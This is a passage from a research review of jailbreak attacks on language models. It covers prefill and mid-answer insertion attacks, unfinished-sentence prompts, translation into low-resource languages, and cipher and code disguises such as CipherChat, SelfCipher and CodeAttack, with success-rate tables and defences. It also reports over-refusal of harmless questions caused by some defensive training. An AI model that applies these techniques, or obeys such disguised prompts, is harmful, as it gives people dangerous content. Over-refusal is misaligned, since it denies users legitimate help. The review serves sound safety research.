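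All positions share the same weights, so training on the first tokens could still change later predictions as a side effect. Lyu and colleagues show that near-certain predictions are also hard to change. A standard measure of how strongly the probabilities respond to changes in the logits stays below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, or 0.2 for ε = 0.02. The later predictions are therefore still nearly certain after one training step, so the same argument applies to the next. Repeating it for every step gives their main theorem, that the finished model stays close to the base model at later positions. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, because the later tokens of both the refusal and the harmful answer give small gradients.

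The theorem requires smaller training steps when there are more of them, which limits how far training can move the weights in total. Part of the result follows directly from this condition. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training within this limit succeeds in aligning the first tokens.

Long refusals are another difficulty, because the small gradients from many later tokens can add up. In the example, the gradients from 48 later tokens would together match the first token's gradient if they all changed the weights in the same direction.

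### Later probabilities nearer 0.5

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the actual next token rose sharply over the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5, far from certainty. They call this a "soft" version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where a writer can word the same thought in many ways.

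The theorem gives no useful limit when ε = 0.5, because the bound $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ equals 1, which every possible set of probabilities satisfies. The gradient at a later token would be −0.5, more than half the size of the gradient at the first token, and a long refusal has many later tokens.

Later tokens can give little training signal even when the base model is uncertain about them, as long as its probabilities match how often each wording occurs in the refusals. Suppose that after "I cannot help with", half the refusals in the training data continue with "that" and half with "this", and that the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5. The gradient on the logit of "that" is −0.5 when "that" is correct and +0.5 when "this" is correct. Over many examples the two cancel, so the average gradient does not change the prediction.

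The measured average doesn't show whether they match, because it could come from evenly balanced choices like this one or from a mixture in which half the tokens have a probability of 0.98 and half have 0.02. With the mixture, many later tokens would give strong gradients. Companies' refusals also tend to have a house style that a base model wouldn't predict exactly, and a model trained repeatedly on a small set of refusals can learn their particular wording.

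A more direct test would measure the average gradient at each token position during refusal training. Qi and colleagues found the largest gradients at the first tokens, but they were training an aligned model on harmful answers, which is the reverse of refusal training.

### Other explanations

Qi and colleagues had offered a simpler explanation, which requires no assumption about the probability of later tokens. Supervised examples almost never show a refusal after a harmful opening. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on answers that the model writes itself, so once the model nearly always starts with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

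Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, prove the point about missing examples. Training on fixed refusals evaluates the model only along those texts, so two models can have exactly the same loss even if one always returns to refusing after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof treats the model's predictions in different contexts as independent. In a real network they depend on shared weights, so training on ordinary refusals may affect recovery, but the training objective doesn't require the model to recover.

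Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses reinforcement learning with a penalty for harmful answers. The contribution of position $t$ to the gradient is, on average over the preceding text:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)$$

$h_t$ is the expected harm of the whole answer once the model has chosen token $t$. If a refusing first word led to a harmful answer 1% of the time and an agreeing one 95% of the time, training would strongly favour the refusing word. If every likely word after "I cannot" led to harm 1% of the time, the choice among them wouldn't affect the expected harm, so the gradient would be zero.

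Young concludes that standard training cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers carry it out. That follows only if the first tokens fully determine whether the answer will be harmful. In Qi and colleagues' tests, many attacks on the aligned Llama model failed even after a 40-token prefill, which suggests that the outcome is often still undecided after the first tokens.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier explanation. They think the longer chains of computation behind later tokens weaken the gradient. They also tested a correction during generation that penalised, at each step, tokens the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%. The result is good evidence that leftover preferences from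 the base model help prefills succeed, but it doesn't favour any of these explanations for why the preferences remain.

### Answers that turn harmful after a refusal

If a model tends to continue in whatever direction its text has taken, an attacker doesn't have to intervene at the start of a response. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off refusals at random points, adding the opening of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Like an ordinary prefill, this requires the attacker to write part of the model's response. The attack success rate was above 75% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B and generally rose with the length of the harmful passage, though as few as ten harmful tokens could redirect an answer.

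The refusals in this test had often run for many tokens before the change, so a longer safe opening would not have prevented it. Lyu and colleagues conclude that deeper alignment helps but is incomplete. A model must also be able to return to refusing after a harmful passage anywhere in its answer.

The 75% probably overstates how often the attack produced harmful text. An attack counted as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no stock refusal phrase, so nonsense or a harmless digression would count. In Xue and colleagues' tests, a similar measure greatly overstated the success of prefills.

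*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) reports the same turn from refusal to harmful answer, without any inserted text, in Qwen2.5-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on harmful data. Among requests for which the model had a 30% to 60% probability of starting with a refusal, nine of ten drew an answer that began as a refusal and then became harmful. The behaviour remained common at higher probabilities of refusal. The harmful training had damaged this model, so the result may not apply to intact ones. The result also fits poorly with the theory of autoregressive consistency, which suggests that a refusal should continue as a refusal.

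### Training on harmful passages in mid-answer

Lyu and colleagues propose a method called adversarial safety alignment. For each harmful request, they pick 32 random points in a refusal and insert the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. They then calculate how strongly the model favours continuing the harm:

$$\Phi=H-R$$

$H$ is the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer. $R$ is the same average for the most likely of four stock refusal openings. The method selects the point with the highest Φ and trains the model to give the refusal from there. Half of each training batch consists of harmless instructions, to preserve the model's other behaviour.

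They compared this with ordinary refusal training and with training on refusals that follow a 50-token prefill. These are the attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens:

| Training | Inserted, 25 | Inserted, 100 | Prefilled, 25 | Prefilled, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a prefill | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
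| Refusals after an insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Insertion training protected much better against insertions but did not consistently improve protection against prefills. On Gemma-2-9B it did worse against prefills at every length (29.2% versus 22.6% at 100 tokens), while on Llama-3.1-8B it did better at 100 tokens (23.1% versus 29.0%). Part of its advantage against insertions may come from training on the same kind of attack used in the test.

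Some protection carried over to attacks outside the training data. An automatic search for an attack string succeeded on 2.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, compared with 34.5% for the original model. Lyu and colleagues did not run this test on the model trained with prefills, so the gain may not be specific to insertions.

Another weakness of the comparison with prefill training is that the version tested here always used 50-token prefills, whereas Qi and colleagues' original method mixed prefills of many lengths with immediate refusals. The experiments also don't compare searching for the worst point with choosing one at random, or measure over-refusal. Lyu and colleagues present their method as a first attempt.

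#### Learning from the model's own answers

Inserted passages come from a fixed set of harmful answers, which may differ from what a model writes under attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore train the model on harmful answers it produces itself in response to jailbreak prompts. A frozen copy of the model receives the same request without the jailbreak, sometimes with an added instruction to refuse. At each token of the harmful answer, training moves the attacked model's predictions towards the copy's, which often favour switching to a refusal.

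They prove a limit on the difference between the two models' probabilities of eventually refusing from a given point:

$$|r_{\text{attacked}}-r_{\text{copy}}|\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

$K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over possible continuations. If $K$ is 0.02, the probabilities they assign to any outcome differ by at most 0.1. If $K$ is 2, the limit is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. Even a small divergence helps only if the copy itself would switch to a refusal. Training uses an approximation of $K$.

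The researchers ran several attacks on each request and counted it as answered if any of them worked. The new method cut the attack success rate from 100% to 14% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 100% to 8% on Llama-3-8B. A rival method, which trains on attacks paired with fixed refusals, left the rates at 44% and 47%. After eight prefilled tokens, the Qwen model trained with the rival method no longer refused directly, but mostly produced broken text and sometimes complied. The new method kept a substantial share of refusals, though its advantage narrowed as the prefill grew.

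It taught the models to turn back more often, but it also made them much worse at telling when they should, which caused severe over-refusal. The Qwen model had answered 84.0% of XSTest's harmless questions before the training and answered 31.2% after it, compared with 50.0% under the rival method. Llama fell from 80.0% to 44.0%, slightly better than the rival's 42.4%. Qwen refused 64% of the questions with harmless figurative language, and it called stopping a Python process inappropriate before explaining how to do it.

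### Unfinished sentences

A user can also leave a sentence for the model to finish. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, wrote each of 210 restricted questions in two forms. One was an ordinary question, and the other used one of nine kinds of linking phrase to run on into an unfinished sentence. They tested Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, mainly with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

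The average attack success rate was 26.4% for complete questions and 38.4% for unfinished ones. A judge model scored harm from 0 to 1, and any score above zero counted as a success. With a threshold of 0.5, the rates were 13.8% and 25.0%, so the gap did not depend on counting responses with low harm scores. Human judges also found a gap when they checked one kind of ending on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the rates were 24.8% and 47.1%.

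The effect depended heavily on whether the prompt included the usual markers for the user's and assistant's turns. Unfinished questions raised the success rate on the same Llama model from 32.9% to 57.9% without the markers, but only from 16.7% to 18.2% with them, an increase that could be due to chance. On Qwen3-4B, the increase was larger with the markers (from 42.4% to 65.5%) than without them (from 24.3% to 32.6%), so the markers are not a dependable defence.

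The models usually produced harmful text before the end of the sentence and refused after it. Kim, Park and Choi suggest that a refusal fits badly in the middle of a sentence that is leading to something else. The differences between endings are consistent with this. Phrases that led into a method or a series of steps worked best as attacks. A phrase that introduced a correction made the models safer than a complete question did, perhaps because it let them change direction naturally.

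#### Tuning on three endings

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts, each paired with an immediate refusal. The prompts ended in a bare comma, a phrase introducing an example or a phrase introducing a method. The model became much safer only on prompts that ended by introducing a method. It hardly improved on the other two kinds, although it had trained on them too.

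Of the endings missing from the training data, one became less vulnerable and most of the others became somewhat more vulnerable. The tuning helped more with complete questions, which it had not targeted, than with unfinished ones. Kim, Park and Choi think the model learned to treat one distinctive phrase as a warning sign, but that phrases that introduce examples are too common in harmless text to serve as one. They did not test this explanation separately.

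On Qwen3-4B, the same approach led to earlier refusals but also to more frequent harmful answers and worse writing. The researchers suggest that this model normally reinterprets a harmful request as a safe one, and that training it to refuse abruptly disrupted this behavior.

### Must coherence and refusal conflict?

A model that refuses in the middle of a sentence breaks the grammar, but if it finishes the sentence first, it may give the harmful information before it refuses. A broken sentence matters little if the text is harmful. The practical question is whether a model can learn to stop mid-sentence in harmful text without writing worse elsewhere.

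Coherent prose often changes direction, and *SafeRI* (2026) uses this in training models that handle both images and text. Its training examples keep an answer up to just before the first clearly risky token, add a short statement that the assistant should stop, and then continue safely. The whole answer remains coherent even though it rejects its own beginning.

A developer can also encourage recovery directly. Young derives a penalty that applies whenever a model doesn't start to recover after a harmful passage. When the first tokens have already determined the harm, the penalty adds a fixed amount β to the log-odds of recovery in the ideal solution. With β = 5, a 1% chance of recovery becomes about 60%. In principle, ordinary answers need not change much, because they seldom contain harmful passages.

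Experiments on the models' neurons gave similar results. Kim, Park and Choi identified a small group of neurons associated with continuing a text and reduced their activity to a quarter of its normal level. The model then refused more harmful prompts, while the number of harmless prompts it answered and its scores on three general tests changed little. Doubling the activity of neurons associated with ending a sentence also made the model refuse sooner, but quadrupling it made the model begin to write about unrelated things.

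Akhondzadeh and colleagues' models refused harmless questions that they could have answered coherently from the start, which suggests that recognising harm is the harder problem. Zhang and colleagues' probes suggest that a model may already contain the information needed to recognise harm, but that this information isn't clear at first. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart at the assistant header just after the prompt, but became easier to tell apart at headers inserted later in the answer.

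## Requests translated into languages with little training data

An attacker can translate a request into a language such as Zulu and translate the answer back. Zulu is a low-resource language, meaning there is little text in it to train on. Many studies classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. High-resource languages have more than 1%, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) gives Zulu's share as 0.0011%. In a trillion tokens of training text with the same proportions, 11 million would be Zulu, about as much as a hundred novels.

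### How a model can answer in Zulu

A hundred novels in a language can teach a model grammar and vocabulary but very little chemistry or law, which it can learn from text in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research which found that models often represent a meaning similarly across languages and often use English as an intermediate step. A model that learned a subject in English then needs only enough Zulu to connect the Zulu words to what it learned.

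Refusals can carry over to these languages in the same way, but models are trained on far less refusal data than pretraining text, and most of the refusal data is in English. A model may also process a Zulu request well enough to attempt an answer but not detect the harm clearly enough to refuse. This would be the same kind of mismatched generalization as with requests encoded in Base64.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

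Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 with no other disguise, translated the answers into English and labelled them by hand. The table below shows the results for English and five of the languages. Its last column leaves out the unclear answers.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear answers |
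|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |

Unclear answers included repeated phrases, translations of the request and misreadings, such as mistaking a computer script for a theatre script. In Hmong, GPT-4 rarely refused, but two-thirds of its answers were useless to an attacker. In Scots Gaelic, it usually understood the request and gave harmful answers about as often as it refused.

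The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests for which an attacker who tries all four low-resource languages gets an answer in at least one. The equivalent rate was 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. A role-play jailbreak in English succeeded on 56% of the requests and produced more detailed answers than translation did.

### Accidental and deliberate harm

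Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, distinguished people who happen to ask in their own language from attackers who choose a language to get round a refusal. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English requests into nine languages. To represent accidental harm, the researchers sent the translations as they were. GPT-4 judged the answers after machine translation into English, and in a smaller test it had agreed closely with human judges. The shares of unsafe answers were:

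| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Bengali accounts for much of the low-resource average. Its rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo was 28.3%, while Swahili and Javanese averaged about 8%, less than the medium-resource languages. A language's share of the web is therefore only a rough guide to the risk.

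The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. On the same version of GPT-4, Deng and colleagues measured 12.7% for Bengali, and Yong and colleagues measured 13.3%. But Deng and colleagues classed Bengali as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues classed it as medium-resource, and only Yong and colleagues tested languages as rare as Zulu and Hmong.

To test deliberate misuse, Deng and colleagues put an English role-play jailbreak before each translated request. The rate of unsafe responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo was 72.1% for English requests and averaged 80.9% for the other languages. For GPT-4, the figures were 28.3% and 40.7%. Most of the effect came from the jailbreak, and once it was added, how rare the language was made little difference. When the researchers translated the jailbreak too, the average for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource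 languages, probably because the model understood the jailbreak less well in them.

### Harmful answers and irrelevant ones

A model that often misunderstands a language can look safe because it gives few harmful answers. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, therefore used two measures:

$$\text{harmful rate}=\frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful}+\text{harmless}},\qquad \text{following rate}=1-\frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all answers}}$$

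"Harmless" here means that the model recognised the request and declined. In nine high-resource languages, GPT-4 had a harmful rate of 0% to 2% and a following rate of 98% to 100%. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate was 25% to 38% and the following rate was 65% to 82%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all answers that were harmful. For Igbo, spoken mainly in Nigeria, that share is 0.38 × 0.72, or about 27%.

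### Safety training in translation

The obvious fix is to translate the safety data. Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo generate 50 English examples, 30% of them about unsafe requests and the rest about ordinary ones, and translate them into the nine test languages. They then fine-tuned the model on all 500 examples. The average rate of unsafe answers outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0% for plain requests, and from 80.9% to 60.0% with the role-play jailbreak. The tests covered only languages in the training data, so they don't show whether other languages would benefit too.

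Deng and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples from none to all. A larger share made the model safer but less accurate on ordinary language and common-sense questions. They suspect that accuracy fell because the refusals were too brief, and suggest training on fuller explanations of why a request is unsafe. The smaller share of ordinary examples may also have contributed. The accuracy tests had only 30 questions per language, too few to measure the loss precisely.

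Shen and colleagues got a much weaker result. They translated a large set of safety data into five high-resource and five low-resource languages and trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on it. They also tested Meta's own chat version. These are the average harmful rates:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, translated data | 57.4% | 70.6% |
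| Reinforcement learning, translated data | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Training on translated data lowered the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points in high-resource languages and by 2 to 10 in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, the reward model used for reinforcement learning scored the better answer higher only 49.4% of the time, no better than chance.

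#### Does pretraining set the limit?

Shen and colleagues conclude that pretraining included too little text in low-resource languages for the model to learn from safety examples in them. The base model was about equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages. A gap appeared only after safety training, even though the safety data was balanced across languages. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't help either.

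The argument is plausible, but the direct test of it is weak. Shen and colleagues repeated the supervised training on a Llama 2 model with additional multilingual pretraining. Its harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages and 55.0% in high-resource ones. Both rates were 2.4 percentage points lower than without the extra pretraining, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

Poor translations could also explain part of the result. The translation program probably makes more mistakes in Kamba or Igbo than in French, and the researchers did not compare its output with human translations. Meta's chat version also had a harmful rate 23 points below the base model's in low-resource languages, so later training can achieve more than these translated examples did. The success on GPT-3.5 Turbo fits the pretraining view if that model already knew its nine languages fairly well.

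### Is refusal represented the same way in every language?

Researchers can look for refusal inside an open-weight model by recording its internal state as it reads harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages is known as the refusal direction:

$$r=\text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}})-\text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

If this direction controls refusal, the model should refuse less when researchers remove it from the internal state, and more when they add it.

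Wang and colleagues identified the direction in models' activations that corresponds to refusal in each of 14 languages. The directions were nearly parallel, and removing the English one made the models answer harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well. The models thus seem to use one refusal mechanism for most of the languages.

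The exception was Yoruba, the least-resourced language in the set. The three main models failed to refuse 57% to 83% of harmful Yoruba requests even with nothing removed. Wang and colleagues think that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, so the shared mechanism receives a weaker signal. Their measure of separation only partly supports this. In Llama-3.1-8B, separation was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the model failed to refuse 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

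Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three languages and tested Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures count every answer that isn't a refusal, so they may include nonsensical answers. Adding the English refusal direction cut the rate to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

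Removing the direction taken from Tajik raised the rate from about 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. Ivanova concludes that directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik have no reliable effect in any language, but that is too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction seems to be a noisy version of the shared one.

#### Recognising harm without refusing

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) asked whether models fail to detect harmful requests in low-resource languages, or detect them but fail to refuse. They tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

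The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far the model's internal state lay along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in languages where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 5. Harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Yoruba, while harmless ones average 2 in English and 0 in Yoruba. The two kinds are still easy to tell apart in Yoruba, but most of the harmful requests score below 5, so the model doesn't refuse them.

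If so, a developer could fix much of the problem by moving the threshold. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal states, calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, and used it to strengthen or weaken the harmfulness direction while the model answered. This widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points without changing the model's weights.

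A new threshold may not be enough for every request. After allowing for each language's overall weakness, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were still harder to handle safely than in English. Many of these requests concerned theft or weapons.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the English refusal direction appears when a model reads harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It was under 10% in nearly every case. The main exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%.

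This doesn't necessarily contradict Aziz and colleagues, because a small signal can still separate two groups if the scores within each group vary little. But some of the values were negative, including the one for Amharic in Llama, and a weak signal alone can't explain those. The studies used different requests and different layers of the models, which may account for the rest. Oppong and colleagues also examined only internal states, whereas Aziz and colleagues showed that changing the direction changes what the model does.

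### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap has narrowed a good deal in leading commercial models, at least for the languages researchers have retested. Marx and Dunaiski sent 47 requests from Deng and colleagues' set to seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). In 2023, GPT-4 had given harmful answers to 53% of a different set of requests in Zulu. In Marx and Dunaiski's tests, language clearly affected how many answers were irrelevant. Its effect on how many were harmful was not statistically significant, but with so few requests the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

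The models were more vulnerable in longer conversations designed to wear down refusals, but translation gave attackers no advantage there. The average success rate was 73% in English and 49% in machine-translated Zulu. Native speakers who adapted their messages as they went raised the Zulu rate to 62%. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this increase to better translation, but the English rate also rose, to 88%, without translation, so adapting the messages probably helped too.

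*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated Deng and colleagues' test on 13 newer models. On average, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was close to zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 2.8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

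These averages probably understate the gap for plain requests. The test produced 81,900 answers, twice the 40,950 that 13 models would give to 315 requests in ten languages, so the total seems to include the version with the role-play jailbreak. In 2023 that jailbreak had largely hidden the differences between languages. The low-resource group also included only Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

Small open-weight models released in 2024 show the largest recent gaps, for languages such as Tajik, Bashkir and Yoruba. We can't tell how much of the improvement extends to these languages without testing the leading models in them.

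*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which mixing languages within one request drew unsafe answers more often than using English alone. According to *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of research on mixed-language text, the attack success rate in that study rose as requests combined more languages, especially low-resource ones. Marx and Dunaiski describe another test in which randomly translating individual words produced harmful answers 67% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4. All these results predate the current models.

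### People who are not attacking anything

Many people mix languages in everyday speech, and Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that around 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages. These people can encounter weaker safeguards just by writing as they normally do. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to hide self-harm from others, so an unsafe answer mainly endangers the user. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded safely in English and Chinese but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

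The measured rates don't show how often ordinary users get harmful answers. Most of the requests in Deng and colleagues' test came from people trying to provoke such answers, and ordinary users seldom write such requests. Translated English requests may also differ from what speakers of these languages would ask.

A separate safety filter may not make up for the model's weakness. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of such filters in African languages, found that they scored best in English, so English results overstate the protection that people writing in other languages get. Making a model more cautious in other languages can also lead it to refuse harmless requests. In Lee and colleagues' tests, some models refused such requests about twice as often in Korean as in English.

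## Requests written in ciphers or as program code

Requests written in ciphers or program code differ from the conversations in safety training data much more than requests translated into Zulu do, yet capable models can read many of them. A simple cipher replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "fdw". The 2023 tests of GPT-4 had already used Base64 to disguise requests. Two larger studies compared several disguises and looked for the part of the prompt that makes the attack succeed.

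### CipherChat

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called CipherChat. Its prompt gives the model the role of a cipher expert, explains the cipher and shows three harmful answers written in it. The request follows in the same cipher, and an ordinary program deciphers the reply. The role, the harmful examples and the encoding might each make the model less likely to refuse.

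The researchers tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in Chinese and English, with 199 requests in each of 11 subjects. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were unsafe. People checked its judgments on requests about crime and found that 96.3% were right.

#### Valid answers and unsafe answers

Yuan and colleagues called an answer valid if it was natural and relevant to the request, so that they could tell safety from a failure to understand. They had people check 50 answers for each cipher. The unsafe rate is the share of all answers, valid or not, that the judge found unsafe. These are the results for English requests about crime. A dash means the model gave hardly any valid answers.

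| Form of the request | GPT-3.5 valid | GPT-3.5 unsafe | GPT-4 valid | GPT-4 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain English after three harmful examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Shifted alphabet | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII (a number for each character) | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Plain English in a prompt that mentions a cipher | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

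As the title of the study suggests, Yuan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was less safe because it was more capable. One can check this by splitting the unsafe rate in two, assuming that invalid answers are never unsafe:

$$P(\text{unsafe})=P(\text{valid})\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{valid})$$

For ASCII, the second factor is 0.372/0.48, or about 0.78, for GPT-3.5 and 0.68 for GPT-4. GPT-4's unsafe rate was higher entirely because it read the code more often. When GPT-3.5 could read a request, it was about as likely as GPT-4 to give an unsafe answer, though this estimate is rough because the 48% comes from only 50 answers.

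In the last row, both models understood nearly everything, but GPT-4 gave unsafe answers almost twice as often as the other model, so a difference in comprehension can't explain the gap. Yuan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's unsafe answers partly to its greater skill at following instructions, which may be the main cause here.

However, a model can understand a code and still respond safely. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid answers to 96% of the ASCII requests, and none of those answers were unsafe.

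#### A cipher in name only

The prompt in the last row, which Yuan and colleagues call SelfCipher, tells the model that it is an expert in an unspecified code and must communicate in it. But the harmful examples, the request and the answer are all in ordinary language. The researchers report that SelfCipher worked better than real ciphers in almost all cases. The results were closer on requests about crime, where SelfCipher ranked first in two of the four combinations of model and language. On GPT-4 in English, it came second to the shifted alphabet by five requests out of 199.

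To find out why it worked, they removed or replaced parts of the prompt. These are the unsafe rates for GPT-4 in English:

| Prompt | Morse code | Shifted alphabet | ASCII | SelfCipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| Without the role | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
| Without examples | – | – | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| With harmless examples | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

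The second row is the best evidence that encoding matters. With harmful examples but no role, encoded requests drew unsafe answers more than half the time, compared with 1% for plain requests. Encoding was not always enough, since the rate for ASCII fell to 2.0% when harmless examples replaced the harmful ones, though the rate for Morse code was still 39.7%. SelfCipher, which encodes nothing, worked only with both the role and the harmful examples.

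The wording of the role also mattered, as the rate for SelfCipher fell from 70.9% to 1.0% when the researchers told GPT-4 that it was an expert in English instead of a code. They suggest that language models have a "secret cipher" of their own, and note that GPT-4 answered strings of jumbled characters with similar strings. But a reply that looks like code need not contain a message. A simpler explanation is that the role may signal that this is not a normal conversation, and the examples then show what sort of answer to give. That would make SelfCipher a mixture of role play and in-context learning.

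The effect also varied widely between models. SelfCipher's unsafe rate was 70% on Falcon-Chat, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters, but 6% on Claude 2 and between 0% and 24% on three Llama 2 models. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested SelfCipher on a different set of requests and reported a success rate of 39% on the same version of GPT-4 and an average of 9% over eight models.

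A test on newer models also suggests that the persona can matter more than the disguise. In *Poisoned Skills* (2026), researchers hid a persona-based jailbreak in an instruction file that AI agents read. This raised the average attack success rate across seven models from 0.5% to 44.8%. Also disguising the harmful content did not increase success overall, although the effect varied by model. The more robust models may have failed to decode the disguised content, or decoded it and refused.

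### CodeAttack

Ren and colleagues turned the request into a programming task. The model receives an unfinished program that stores the request as data. To complete the program, the model has to recover the request and write the answer into another variable. The prompt looks much more like the code that models learned to complete in pretraining than like the material used in safety training, which is mostly questions and refusals in ordinary language.

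The researchers gave eight models 520 harmful requests, with one attempt at each. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with people 95% of the time. The program stored the request in one of three ways: as a whole sentence, as separate words, or as separate words in a different order. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Whole sentence | Separate words | Reordered words |
|---|---|---|---|
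| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama, 70 billion parameters | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

Ren and colleagues say that the attack succeeds more than 80% of the time on every model. That is roughly true if the best version is picked for each model, but no single version exceeded 80% on all eight.

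#### Distance from ordinary language

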